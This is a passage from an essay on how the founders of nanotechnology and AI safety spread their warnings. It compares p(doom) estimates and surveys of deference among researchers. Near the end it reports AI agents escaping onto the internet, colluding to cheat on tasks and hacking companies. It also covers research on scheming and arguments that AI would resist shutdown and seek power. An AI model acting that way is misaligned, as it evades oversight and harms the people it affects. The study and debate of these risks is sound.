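Smalley also worried about public support. He had called Drexler's scenario a "fuzzy-minded nightmare dream" that shouldn't scare people away from nanotechnology. In his final letter, he told Drexler, "You and people around you have scared our children." He wrote that he had read the 30 best essays that local schoolchildren had written about nanotechnology. Nearly half assumed that self-replicating robots were possible, and most of the children were deeply worried.

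This concern gave him a reason to prefer one answer, though it doesn't make his chemistry wrong. Drexler had a reason to prefer one answer too, because he chaired the Foresight Institute, which he had co-founded to prepare society for such technologies. He sensibly asked for an independent scientific review.

Drexler had popularised the word "nanotechnology" for machines that build with atomic precision, but by then other scientists and companies were using it for many kinds of work with very small structures, including new materials and coatings. He began to call his own idea "molecular manufacturing". According to The New Atlantis (2004), American lawmakers who discussed nanotechnology's industrial potential were thinking of Drexler's version, while its business advocates dismissed that version as fantasy. If so, the field benefited from Drexler's promises even though people in it rejected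 his warnings.

According to the same article, nobody had been able to sustain a scientific case against him. But a design can survive criticism because nobody has tried hard to test it. In 2006 a US National Academies committee reviewed the idea at Congress's request. It concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict how well such machines would work, and recommended experiments.

The lack of an assembler is also weak evidence against the idea, just as an early number's survival is weak evidence that it is right when nobody could have exposed a mistake in it. Few people have tried to build one, so there would probably be none yet even if the idea were sound. A funding agency that turns down an idea therefore also prevents the research that could justify its decision.

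### Drexler changes his mind

Drexler and Chris Phoenix's 2004 paper *Safe Exponential Manufacturing* argued that molecular manufacturing doesn't need self-replicating machines. A factory the size of a desktop printer, full of tiny parts that can't copy themselves, would be simpler and more efficient. So nobody would have a practical reason to do the difficult engineering a runaway replicator requires, although one is physically possible.

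In *You have been 'grey gooed'*, Drexler (2004) explained that he had included a worst case in his book because he feared readers would be too excited by the benefits to think about the risks. He still thought he had been right to warn people, but wished he had chosen a less catchy name than "grey goo" and described the desktop factory sooner. He also wrote that researchers had begun to drop small self-replicating systems from their designs more than a decade earlier. In a later comment on a journal article, he said the original ideas were "thoroughly obsolete" by 1992.

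In 2000, Joy alarmed readers with grey goo, a scenario that its author had already moved away from but by then had little power to withdraw. Grey goo lasted because it was a vivid story, whereas climate scientists and regulators keep early numbers partly because other people have come to rely on them.

Drexler's revision is only moderately reassuring. He had found a better design on paper, not a new experimental result, and the goo scenario had become an obstacle to the research he wanted governments to fund. His argument also covers only accidents, since someone who wanted to cause destruction might build a replicator despite the difficulty. He acknowledged this, writing that the chief danger was what people would choose to do with powerful technologies. The early debate in both fields had focused on accidents.

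### How the two cases differ

Biologists could test Berg's fears with ordinary bacteria, mice and volunteers, and repeat any result they doubted, but Drexler's critics would have needed to test a machine that didn't exist. A good theory can sometimes replace a test. Joy mentions that physicists working on the first atomic bomb worried it might set fire to the atmosphere. Before the first explosion, he says, a revised calculation put the danger at about three in a million. They could calculate this because they understood the nuclear reactions fairly well. Drexler and Smalley also argued from theory, but they disagreed about which chemical reactions would work.

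The two founders also had different access to institutions. Berg led a committee of the National Academy, federal agencies paid for his conference, and the main funder of the research adopted his rules almost at once. Drexler had a small institute and a popular book. If their positions had been reversed, Drexler might have got his experiments and Berg might have struggled to get scientists to pause. Berg had the advantage in both access and ease of testing, so we can't tell how much each contributed to the difference in outcome.

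We also can't learn from these cases how often founders' warnings are right, because people remember the cases for the public fights that followed. Suppose founders gave 100 warnings, of which 10 were right. If historians remember 8 of those 10 but only 9 of the 90 false alarms, nearly half of the remembered warnings will have been right, although the true rate is one in ten. The bias could also run the other way, since a correct warning is easier to forget when it leads people to prevent the disaster.

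In 1971 Andrew Lewis, a young NIH virologist, was reluctant to share some hybrid viruses unless the receiving laboratories agreed to take precautions. Watson wanted the viruses and listed ways to force him to hand them over. Lewis sent them the next month but kept pressing his superiors, and the NIH eventually required outside researchers to sign an agreement, which some failed to honour. Few people outside the specialty have heard of his warning, and nobody knows whether the precautions prevented any harm.

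Some warnings are missing from the historical record because founders never gave them. Speaking out put Berg at the centre of a national controversy, and Distillations' *An Absolute Good?* (2025) describes his reluctance to say whether he regretted it. Founders who saw what happened to him or to Drexler may have decided to keep quiet. The record also can't include a correct warning of human extinction that people ignored, because nobody would be left to record it.

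## Who founded AI safety, and how did their view of the danger spread?

AI safety has two groups of founding figures. One began with a statistician in 1965 and worried about intelligent machines decades before anyone could build them. The other developed deep learning, the method behind today's AI, and two of its three best-known members became alarmed only in 2023, when it was working better than they had expected. Most of these founders accept similar arguments about why AI could be dangerous, but their estimates of p(doom) range from under 0.01 percent to 99.5 percent.

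### From one argument to a funded field

I. J. Good was a British statistician who broke codes with Alan Turing during the Second World War. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he imagined a machine that could far outdo any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". He thought the first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, as long as it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

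Good also thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine before 2000. That forecast failed, but his argument survived because it concerns what would happen after such a machine is built, whenever that is. He later became gloomier. He had opened the 1965 article by claiming that human survival depended on building the machine early, but James Barrat reports in *Our Final Invention* (2013) that by 1998 Good wanted to replace "survival" with "extinction". Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* cites a similar warning from the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who wrote in a 1960 essay that capable machines might come to dominate people.

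Eliezer Yudkowsky, the field's most pessimistic founder, turned the argument into a cause. He founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) about 25 years ago, but he joined the field as an enthusiast. According to the New Statesman (2025), the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge made him ecstatic about superhuman intelligence when he was young. He then accepted that AI might turn out malign but thought people could align it with human values. He has since become the best-known prophet of doom.

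*The perils of AI safety's insularity*, a report from the AI news site Transformer, traces the modern field to Yudkowsky. Many prominent researchers say they joined the field because of his essays and his Harry Potter fan fiction, a novel of more than 660,000 words whose hero wins by careful reasoning.

The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the argument an academic form. In a 2003 paper he described a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips, and which would use everything it could reach, including people, for that purpose. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) rests on two claims that much of the field still starts from. The orthogonality thesis is that a very intelligent machine could have almost any goal, so intelligence alone won't make it kind. The instrumental convergence thesis is that almost any goal gives a machine reasons to stay switched on, gather resources and stop people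 from changing the goal.

In 2016 Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, founded the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence at Berkeley. He argued that the danger comes from the usual practice of giving a machine a fixed objective, because people will always leave something out. In *Human Compatible* (2019) he proposed building machines that remain unsure what people want and therefore have a reason to accept correction. His reputation helped spread his view, because computer scientists taught from his textbook and found him harder to ignore than an essayist on the internet.

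Holden Karnofsky, who later led the field's main funder, Open Philanthropy (now called Coefficient Giving), was skeptical at first. In 2012 he published a long criticism of Yudkowsky's institute and advised against donating to it. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (2016), he explained that he had assumed AI experts had good reasons for not worrying and weren't bothering to state them. He stopped believing this as he got to know them better.

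Open Philanthropy's staff didn't adopt Yudkowsky's near-certainty. Joe Carlsmith, who worked there, posted *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* (2021) and reached his estimate by multiplying six probabilities, each of which assumes that the earlier steps have happened:

| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| By 2070, people can afford to build AI that plans and acts capably in the world | 65% |
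| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% |
| Aligning it is much harder than building a misaligned version that still looks attractive to use | 40% |
| Some misaligned systems seek power in very damaging ways | 65% |
| They permanently disempower nearly all of humanity | 40% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product is about 5 percent. Carlsmith later raised his estimate to over 10 percent. His method makes it easy to see where someone disagrees, but small changes at each step compound. Raising every figure except the last to 90 percent would raise the product to 56 percent.

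Paul Christiano connects many of these institutions. He completed a doctorate in learning theory, ran the language model alignment team at OpenAI, and then moved to the Alignment Research Center, according to Filan's (2021) podcast interview with him. He was also a research associate at Bostrom's institute in Oxford. When Open Philanthropy announced a $30 million grant to OpenAI in 2017, it disclosed that two of its technical advisers, Christiano and Dario Amodei, worked at OpenAI and shared a house with Karnofsky.

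Some people took up the founders' questions and reached very different answers. Yudkowsky wanted people to fear artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can, but he also helped inspire OpenAI, which is trying to build it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that Yudkowsky "got many of us interested in AGI" and was "critical in the decision to start OpenAI", as quoted by Kushner in *How A.I. Could Reincarnate Your Dead Grandparents*.

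### Where Yudkowsky and Christiano disagree

In June 2022 Yudkowsky published *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons to expect AI to kill everyone. He argued that most of the danger comes from having to succeed on the "first critical try". In his view, researchers can safely experiment on weak systems, but a system strong enough to kill everyone will raise new problems. Methods that worked on weaker systems may then fail, leaving nobody alive to fix them.

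In Yudkowsky's view, a careful developer can't just stop, because within about two years several others will be able to build something equally dangerous. To prevent this, the developer would have to use a powerful AI to do something as drastic as destroying the world's advanced computer chips, which he thinks no AI weak enough to be harmless could do. He wrote that if someone had an AI that could do this with less than a 50 percent chance of killing over a billion people, "I'll take it." Kraus (2025) recalls in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* that two months earlier, in what was ostensibly an April Fool's joke, Yudkowsky had announced that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity".

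*Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) lists 19 agreements and 27 disagreements. Christiano agreed that AI systems have a good chance of deliberately and permanently taking control from people, perhaps in a sudden coup. He agreed that experts may still be arguing about the danger when it arrives, that governments may respond badly, and that no existing plan for alignment was likely to work without a lot of revision. He also agreed that companies could build profitable AI without solving alignment, so ordinary commercial failures wouldn't force them to.

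Christiano disagreed with Yudkowsky mainly about how much people can learn before they run a system that could take over. He accepted that they must get alignment right the first time they run one, but he thought they could learn a great deal from smaller failures before then. He expected AI to improve gradually, so that systems a little too weak to be catastrophic would already be speeding up research, including alignment research. Yudkowsky tended to describe a machine that suddenly invents lethal nanotechnology in a world that otherwise looks much like today's.

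They also used different comparisons. Pessimists point out that evolution selected people for having descendants, yet people use contraception. They take this as a sign that training an AI for one goal may produce another. Christiano thought animal breeding was a better comparison, because AI trainers, like breeders, choose what to select for and can check the results as they go. He wrote that people bred for friendliness would quite likely be friendly, at least within the current range of human behaviour.

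Christiano also saw no particular reason to defer to Yudkowsky on what a workable plan looks like. MIRI had failed to find a formula for corrigibility, a machine's tendency to accept correction from people. Christiano thought this was weak evidence that the problem cannot be solved, since so few people had worked on it. He pointed out that Yudkowsky had wrongly bet against the discovery of the Higgs boson, a subatomic particle, and had expected advanced AI to come from a small group instead of a large industry.

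Christiano's reply contains no probability, but he published his numbers the next year. *Graphical representations of Paul Christiano's doom model* breaks them down further. He put the chance of an AI takeover at 22 percent, including 7 percentage points for a takeover by smarter AI that the first systems build. He put the chance that most people die at 20 percent, including 9 points for causes other than a takeover, such as more destructive wars.

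Yudkowsky has put the chance of doom at 99.5 percent, or odds of 199 to 1. Christiano has put the chance of an AI takeover at 22 percent, or about 0.28 to 1. Moving from Christiano's odds to Yudkowsky's would take evidence about 700 times as likely if doom is coming as if it isn't. The real gap is larger, because Christiano's figure includes takeovers that most people survive. Yudkowsky didn't offer evidence that strong. Christiano complained that Yudkowsky mostly reasoned from first principles or drew controversial conclusions from uncontroversial facts.

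Later events haven't settled the argument. One commenter on *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* thinks Christiano has predicted AI progress only slightly better than Yudkowsky. Christiano gave AI about an 8 percent chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, half of Yudkowsky's estimate. AI systems won gold that year. The same commenter reports that Christiano now gives only a 40 percent chance to the gradual takeoff he once expected, in which the economy doubles over four years before it first doubles in one.

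### The people who built deep learning

Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for their work on deep learning. They had believed for decades that a large network of simple units could learn intelligent behaviour from examples, without a programmer writing the rules. They taught this to students who went on to lead the industry, including Hinton's student Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI. This belief is about how to build AI, and someone can hold it alongside any view of the danger.

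Hinton was pessimistic long before 2023. *The Doomsday Invention* (2015), Raffi Khatchadourian's profile of Bostrom, reports that Hinton told Bostrom he was in the "hopeless" camp himself, because he thought governments would use AI to terrorise people. But Hinton didn't expect AI to match people before 2070, and he found the prospect of discovery too attractive to stop his research.

In 2023 Geoffrey Hinton changed his mind about how soon AI would overtake people, and gave two reasons in an interview with *MIT Technology Review*. The first was that language models knew far more than any person with perhaps a trillion connections, compared with about a hundred trillion in a human brain, so their way of learning might be better than the brain's. The second was that thousands of copies of a network can each learn something different and share it immediately, while people have to explain things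 to each other slowly. He resigned from Google so that he could talk freely about the risks, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026). In 2023 he put the chance of catastrophe at about 10 percent, and a year later he raised his estimate.

凤凰网's *“AI教父”辛顿：AI灾难越来越近* (2026) reports that Hinton told the BBC he once thought the danger was 30 to 50 years away, later thought it was 10 to 20, and now thinks it may be 10 or less.

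Jensen Huang, who runs the chip company Nvidia, objected that Hinton's number isn't based on science or research. Hinton replied that he wasn't making a prediction. He gives a number to show that the danger is serious, and compares it to a car that nobody would get into if they heard it had a 10 percent chance of overturning. His reply concedes much of Huang's point, because a number chosen to convey seriousness doesn't help us judge whether the risk is 5 percent or 30, but that doesn't mean the risk is small.

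Hinton's explanation of why AI might turn on people closely resembles Bostrom's. In Ma (2026), *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*, he warns that AI "may derive subgoals that cause it to want to get rid of people", which describes instrumental convergence. Since he knew Bostrom's work by 2015, we can't count this as an independent discovery. His argument that copies of an AI can share what they learn does come from his own expertise, and it supports the claim that AI could overtake people quickly.

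Bengio changed his view after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. He told a US Senate committee in July 2023 that human-level AI, which he had thought decades or even centuries away, might be only years or a couple of decades off. In a blog post that August, he also explained why he hadn't taken the danger seriously earlier, describing how hard it is for researchers to accept that their own work might contribute to a catastrophe.

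LeCun, who founded Facebook's AI laboratory, had the same training and saw the same progress but remained unworried. In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that people want to dominate others because evolution shaped them to, and that machines won't unless someone builds the urge in. Russell answered in an online debate that even without such an urge, a robot whose goal is to fetch coffee has a reason to stop anyone from switching it off, because it can't fetch coffee when it's off. LeCun replied that nobody clever enough to build such a machine would give it that goal without safeguards. He and Russell therefore disagree, much as Christiano and Yudkowsky do, about whether people will find and fix the faults in time.

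### The estimates side by side

Of the estimates below, Bostrom's comes from *Existential Risks* (2002), an early article about every kind of threat to humanity. Yudkowsky told a New York Times reporter that AI had a 99.5 percent chance of killing him, in a profile that DT Next republished as *DoomsdAI*. His co-author Nate Soares, MIRI's president, has stopped saving for retirement, according to *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn't added to his 401(k) in a decade* (Gioino, 2026). Bengio gave his estimate to the Australian broadcaster ABC, and LeCun's comes from PauseAI's list. Russell made his case in *Human Compatible* without giving a probability.

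| Who | Main assumption passed on | Estimate | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, 2002 | intelligence can serve any goal | at least 25% | existential disaster from any cause |
| Yudkowsky, 2025 | people get one critical try | 99.5% | AI kills the reporter interviewing him |
| Soares, 2026 | the same | over 50% | humanity has less than ten years left |
| Christiano, 2023 | people can learn from smaller failures | 22% | AI takes over |
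| Carlsmith, 2021 | AI may seek power to reach its goals | 5% | existential catastrophe by 2070 |
| Hinton, 2026 | networks may learn better than brains | 10–20% | extinction in the next few decades |
| Bengio, 2023 | human-level AI may be close | about 20% | a catastrophic outcome |
| LeCun, undated | machines want only what people build in | under 0.01% | AI wipes out humanity |

Yudkowsky's premises have spread much further than his estimate of doom. Alexander's *Why I Am Not (As Much Of) A Doomer (As Some People)* (2023) gives an average estimate of about 30 percent among people working on alignment, far below the near certainty that would be common if newcomers had simply copied Yudkowsky. He observed in *AGI Ruin* that none of the big funders in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with its money, seemed to deny orthogonality or instrumental convergence.

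### How newcomers learn the founders' view

*Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed et al., 2024) examines four channels through which the community spreads its ideas: online forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. According to the abstract published by Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre, building the community and producing its knowledge reinforce each other. A student who finds the forums through a discussion group may take career advice from people who post there, and later read papers from the same community for work.

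Career advice can give newcomers an estimate of AI risk while they are choosing a career. In 2017 the advice organisation 80,000 Hours put the risk of a severe AI catastrophe within a century at between 1 and 10 percent. A commenter on Carlsmith's draft recalled this as an example of public estimates being too low. Based on private correspondence that year, the commenter had guessed that at least 80 percent of safety researchers at five leading institutions would put the risk from unsolved technical problems above 10 percent. If that guess was right, the community was understating its fears in public, contrary to the usual accusation that it exaggerates them.

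Forecasts and prizes can also encourage disagreement. In September 2022 the Future Fund, backed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI at 15 percent if people built AGI by 2070. It offered up to $1.5 million for an argument that moved its estimate below 3 percent or above 75 percent. FTX went bankrupt within two months. The offer gave critics an unusually good reason to write to the community, but they had to start from the fund's own estimate and persuade judges the fund had chosen.

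Transformer adds training programmes, money and geography to this list. Applications to MATS, which pairs early-career researchers with mentors, have risen roughly twentyfold in three years, and the programme is now almost as hard to get into as Harvard. A small circle of donors connected with effective altruism pays for much of this training. Coefficient Giving alone has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on the transition to advanced AI. It is also Transformer's main funder, as the article discloses, so the site was criticising a network it depends on.

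Many of these people live in London or the San Francisco Bay Area, where colleagues are often also friends, housemates or partners. Christiano, who later became head of safety at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is married to a senior AI adviser at Coefficient Giving. These ties speed up the work. Alex Altair, who runs a small research team, told Transformer that vetting a stranger takes far more effort than hiring someone he knows. Personal ties also make it riskier to tell people they are wrong, since the person may be a friend, an employer or a donor.

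Influence shows most clearly in what people work on, as it did in the older studies of research specialties. Many newcomers chose mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a model's internal parts produce its behaviour. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called the enthusiasm misguided and blamed it on the views of grantmakers and Anthropic's leaders. Some language model researchers said the newcomers kept reinventing existing methods because they ignored mainstream conferences.

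The founders' concerns also affect who counts as an AI safety researcher. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue that the field should include any work meant to reduce harm from AI, but that its members often reserve the name for work on catastrophes caused by future systems and treat research on bias or privacy as marginal. If members do use the name this way, a survey of "AI safety researchers" will leave out many people who study AI's harms but don't expect extinction, which will raise its average p(doom).

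### The warning from the apes

In the 1970s several teams tried to teach sign language to apes. A chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water" and "bird" near a swan, and her trainers thought she had invented a name for it. She may only have been naming the water and then the bird. Herbert Terrace had hoped that his chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, would make sentences. When he went through the videotapes, he found that Nim was mostly copying or responding to his teachers' signs.

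In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield and colleagues (2025) warned that research on scheming, in which an AI secretly pursues its own goals while appearing to cooperate, could repeat these mistakes. They thought some studies relied too much on striking anecdotes, described models in human terms too readily and lacked a clear theory of what would count as scheming. In a passage that Transformer quotes, they added that the papers came mostly from "a small set of overlapping authors" in a close community that already expected very powerful AI soon. People with that expectation may interpret ambiguous behaviour as a sign of a rogue AI, much as Washoe's trainers interpreted hers as a new word.

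The paper takes the danger seriously and calls for better experiments, with controls that could show the worried researchers to be wrong. For example, if a tester tells a model to reach a goal at all costs and it breaks a rule, the test should also be run without that instruction.

Since then, AI systems have misbehaved outside staged tests. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, list incidents at OpenAI that summer in which groups of AI agents got onto the internet, worked together to cheat on tasks and hacked other companies. These events make it much harder to dismiss such behaviour as something worried researchers read into their results. People can still disagree about what the AI systems intended, just as everyone agreed that Nim moved his hands but argued about what he meant. However, a break-in does damage whether or not the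 AI meant to deceive anyone.

### What the community says in its defence

People in AI safety answer that they built their own institutions because universities didn't want them. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that until recently most academics considered the subject "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, who studies language models, compared academics' suspicion to how people react to someone recruiting for a religion. If that suspicion kept academics from reading the field's work, it also limited the outside criticism the field received.

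They also say that peer review is too slow. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the research group Apollo, pointed out that even the fastest conferences take about three months, a long time in AI. The delay explains why researchers post their work before review, as most people in machine learning do, but not why they would skip review altogether. Krueger has collected other reasons his colleagues give, including that everyone they want to talk to already works with them.

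Commercial pressure may make published work more optimistic about AI than the community is. A former OpenAI researcher told Transformer that the company set a much lower bar for claims about how good AI will be than for claims about its downsides. People who read only what companies publish may therefore see too little evidence of danger.

Their best reply is that they argue in public. *Big Picture AI Safety*, based on interviews with 17 specialists in 2023 and 2024, found the field more divided than outsiders might think. Seven broadly accepted the story of a takeover by misaligned AI, and two explicitly rejected it. Several of the interviewees' criticisms of the field match Transformer's, including insularity and too little independent thought. But everyone interviewed took the danger at least somewhat seriously, and nobody from MIRI was available, so the interviews left out people at both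 ends of the range of opinion.

The community's forums also publish criticism of its habits. *Disciplined iconoclasm*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, urges members to publish in academic journals and talk to people outside their "echo chamber". Another post there, *The AI people have been right a lot*, praised the community's record. A commenter doubted that the community deserved credit for making people think about dangerous AI, since *2001: A Space Odyssey* and *The Terminator* had done so decades earlier.

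But open forums don't guarantee that people say what they think. In the comments under Christiano's reply to *AGI Ruin*, a researcher mentioned privately writing a very similar list of objections when Yudkowsky's essay came out. Yudkowsky asked why the list had been private, and whether people were afraid to disagree with him until Christiano did. He suspected the same thing had happened on his own side, because talk about AI safety became much gloomier after he was the first to say that everyone would die.

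More outsiders with established reputations are now entering AI safety. In 2026, just after winning a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, Jacob Tsimerman announced that he would move into the field. He soon set up an institute for mathematicians who want to work on AI safety, and asked Gowers to join its scientific advisory panel. Gowers was less worried than Tsimerman and had thought much more about climate change than about AI, but he accepted because he didn't know how worried he ought to be.

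## How much do people in AI safety take their estimates from one another?

Nobody has measured how much of a typical p(doom) comes from other people, but four small studies give some indication. In 2022 two researchers asked forum users whom they deferred to on when advanced AI will arrive, but not on how dangerous it will be. Two later studies recorded people's views before and after they read or heard arguments about AI risk. In early 2026 the organisers of a meeting for the field's leaders polled attendees, and commenters have argued about whether the meeting influenced the answers.

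Some deference would be unsurprising. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), drawing on an ethnography of the community by Ahmed and colleagues, notes that members rely heavily on trust and reputation. People who trust each other's judgement about research may well trust each other's risk estimates too, but a description of how the community works can't show how much this has changed anyone's estimate.

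### Whom people say they follow

In October 2022 the researcher Sam Clarke posted *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* on the Effective Altruism Forum. People in the community often quoted their "timelines", meaning their estimates of when advanced AI will arrive, but rarely explained where those estimates came from. Clarke suspected that people were treating one another's views as independent when all of the views came from "the same (e.g.) ten people", which would make everyone too confident. Clarke thought people should also be clearer about deference when they discuss p(doom).

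A commenter recalled that in 2018 over a dozen people said AI was about to reach a certain milestone. When asked why, they said that smart people they trusted had told them. The commenter talked to a couple of those people, who had heard it from others, and traced the claim to Demis Hassabis, the head of the AI company DeepMind. AI reached the milestone about a year later. The dozen people were repeating the opinion of one person who knew what a leading laboratory was doing, but a mistake by him could have spread in the same way.

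Another commenter read Yudkowsky's essays in 2014 and 2015 and thought the argument about unfriendly AI made sense, but admitted to "mostly deferring to Eliezer" because he seemed so much smarter on the subject. This is only one person's account, but it is unusually direct evidence of someone deferring to a founder about the danger itself.

Clarke and McCaffary asked users of the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong to name the people they deferred to most, second-most and third-most on AI timelines, and 91 replied. Clarke (2023) reports in *Deference on AI timelines* that the two most common answers were "myself" and Ajeya Cotra, each at least twice as common as any other. Cotra worked at Open Philanthropy and had written a long report on when developers could afford to train a very capable AI, using the human brain and evolution to estimate how much computing that would take. Next came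 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, then Christiano, Yudkowsky and Karnofsky in some order. All four were named at least twice as often as anyone ranked below them. Giving three points for a first choice, two for a second and one for a third changed the order slightly but not the overall picture.

By 2022, then, fewer respondents deferred on timing to the field's best-known founder than to a researcher at its main funder. But a list of names overstates how many separate sources people had. Clarke and McCaffary thought that some of the views depended on similar assumptions, so they also counted the answers by cluster. They put Cotra, her report, Karnofsky and Christiano in an Open Philanthropy cluster, Yudkowsky and his institute, MIRI, in another, and Kokotajlo in one of his own. A respondent who named Cotra, Karnofsky and Christiano therefore had fewer than three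 independent sources. Clarke also suspected that some of the people named less often deferred to people in the main clusters, which would make influence even more concentrated than it appears from the answers.

The ranking doesn't measure how much weight respondents put on each view. One respondent might put 90 percent of the weight on her own view and 10 percent on Cotra's, while another might split it 55 to 45, and both would give the same ranking.

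"Myself" may also be the least reliable answer. Clarke noted that people in this community consider it cool to have their own view, and a commenter suggested that the survey showed whom people *claim* to defer to. One respondent later admitted they had probably been too eager to claim an independent view, when they had picked up much of it from a group of people they spent time with.

Even an honest respondent might not know what to answer. Clarke doesn't count being persuaded by an argument as deference, but a commenter on the 2022 post replied that what looks like persuasion is often deference. Suppose a respected researcher tells a newcomer that AI is ten years away and gives three technical reasons. The newcomer may think the reasons convinced her, although she can't assess them and would have ignored them if they came from a stranger. She also hasn't heard any counterarguments the researcher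 left out. She could reasonably answer "myself" or give the researcher's name.

Another commenter described "anti-deference", in which people reject a view because of who holds it. If Gary Marcus, a well-known critic of deep learning, says that current methods can't produce human-level AI, some people in the community might become more confident that it is near. Marcus would then have influenced their estimates, but nobody would name him in a survey about deference.

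The 91 respondents were volunteers, and Clarke warned that they probably didn't represent forum users in general, let alone everyone who makes decisions based on timelines. They answered shortly before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and nobody seems to have repeated the survey since, so its ranking is best read as a record of their views at that time. Even then, others chose different sources. A commenter pointed out that Epoch, a research group that studies trends in AI, had given less weight to Cotra and more to the forecasting site Metaculus and a team of forecasters called Samotsvety.

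A commenter on the 2022 post proposed an experiment that would measure deference more directly. Researchers would ask people for a probability, show them someone else's, and ask again. The other person might be an expert on the subject, a professor in another field or a layperson. The commenter suggested comparing the answers with a rule for people who start with no evidence of their own:

new odds = own odds × other person's odds.

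Under this rule, someone who thinks a claim is 60 percent likely and hears 60 percent from an independent source should move to about 69 percent. If both estimates are 20 percent, that person should drop to about 6 percent, because the rule treats 50 percent as neutral and counts each 20 percent as evidence against the claim. There is no agreed neutral starting point for p(doom), so the rule would be a poor standard for judging whether people defer too much. The experiment could still show how far people move, and whether they move further when the other estimate comes from someone famous. Later studies tested people's reactions to arguments instead.

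### Does learning about AI safety make people worry?

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people with graduate training, published papers or professional experience in machine learning. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at a leading conference, and about 10 percent replied. Two-thirds of the respondents were academics and 16 percent worked in industry. About 9 percent, or at most ten people, were AI safety researchers, and most of those came from a Cambridge fellowship that also funded the study.

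Their beliefs tended to fall into two groups. People who saw AI as a "controllable tool" thought future systems wouldn't have goals of their own, people could always switch them off, and others exaggerated the risk of catastrophe. People who saw it as an "uncontrollable agent" expected advanced AI to develop a drive to preserve itself and thought researchers should worry about catastrophe. The table gives average agreement on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

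| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI that outdoes the best scientists is too far away to worry about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Existing methods can produce it | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| People exaggerate the risk of catastrophe | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn AI off if it behaves badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Advanced AI will develop a drive to preserve itself | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |

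The three groups nearly agree about AI self-preservation, one of the founders' central premises, but disagree much more about whether people could switch off an AI that had this drive. Half of all respondents expected the drive to emerge, although only 21 percent knew much about instrumental convergence, the founders' argument for it. Many experts therefore seem to accept the premise without having studied the founders' version, perhaps because they worked it out themselves or absorbed it from journalism and films.

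People who knew the field's vocabulary were more worried. Those more familiar with instrumental convergence tended to agree less that people exaggerate the risk (a correlation of −0.23). Among respondents who knew about scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI more capable than its supervisors), 15 percent thought we can always just turn AI off, compared with 41 percent of the rest. Field suggests that some experts are skeptical because they don't know the research, rather than because they have read it and disagree.

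Reading about AI safety may make people more worried, but the link could also run the other way, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about it. Or both could come from the people they spend time with. Someone who joins a safety fellowship learns the vocabulary and spends months among worried colleagues, and might pick up their concern even without reading anything.

The few safety researchers may also account for much of the difference. Suppose 20 respondents knew about scalable oversight and 3 of them, or 15 percent, thought we can always turn AI off. If 8 of the 20 were safety researchers, who overwhelmingly rejected that statement, then about 3 of the other 12, or 25 percent, accepted it. That is still below 41 percent, but with only 12 people the gap could easily be due to chance.

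An older survey found little sign that researchers who are more familiar with AI safety give it higher priority. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) asked machine learning researchers to rate their familiarity with AI safety from 0 to 4 and to say how much priority it should get. The coefficient relating familiarity to priority was 0.100, with a standard error of 0.086, which is compatible with no relationship. The two results don't contradict each other, because they concern different outcomes, and someone can want more safety research without expecting a catastrophe. But they do make it harder to argue that anyone who learns about the subject will start to worry.

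Field also ran a small experiment. Each participant read one of four passages, chosen at random, and rated the same statements before and after. Three of the passages were by Stuart Russell, from Joy's *Why the future doesn't need us*, and from *Situational Awareness*, a dramatic forecast of the next few years by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth, for comparison, was a WIRED article about preventing misuse of AI that didn't mention extinction. Participants became slightly more worried on average, but the changes were too small to distinguish from chance.

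Field takes this as a sign that experts' worldviews are hard to shift. But only 87 people reached the final part of the survey, or about 22 per passage, so the experiment would probably have missed anything short of a large effect. A passage that takes less than five minutes to read is also a weak test of influences that usually work over years. Readers found Russell's passage the most convincing, but the experiment can't separate his reputation from his argument because no readers were given the same text under an unknown name.

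### An evening at Harvard

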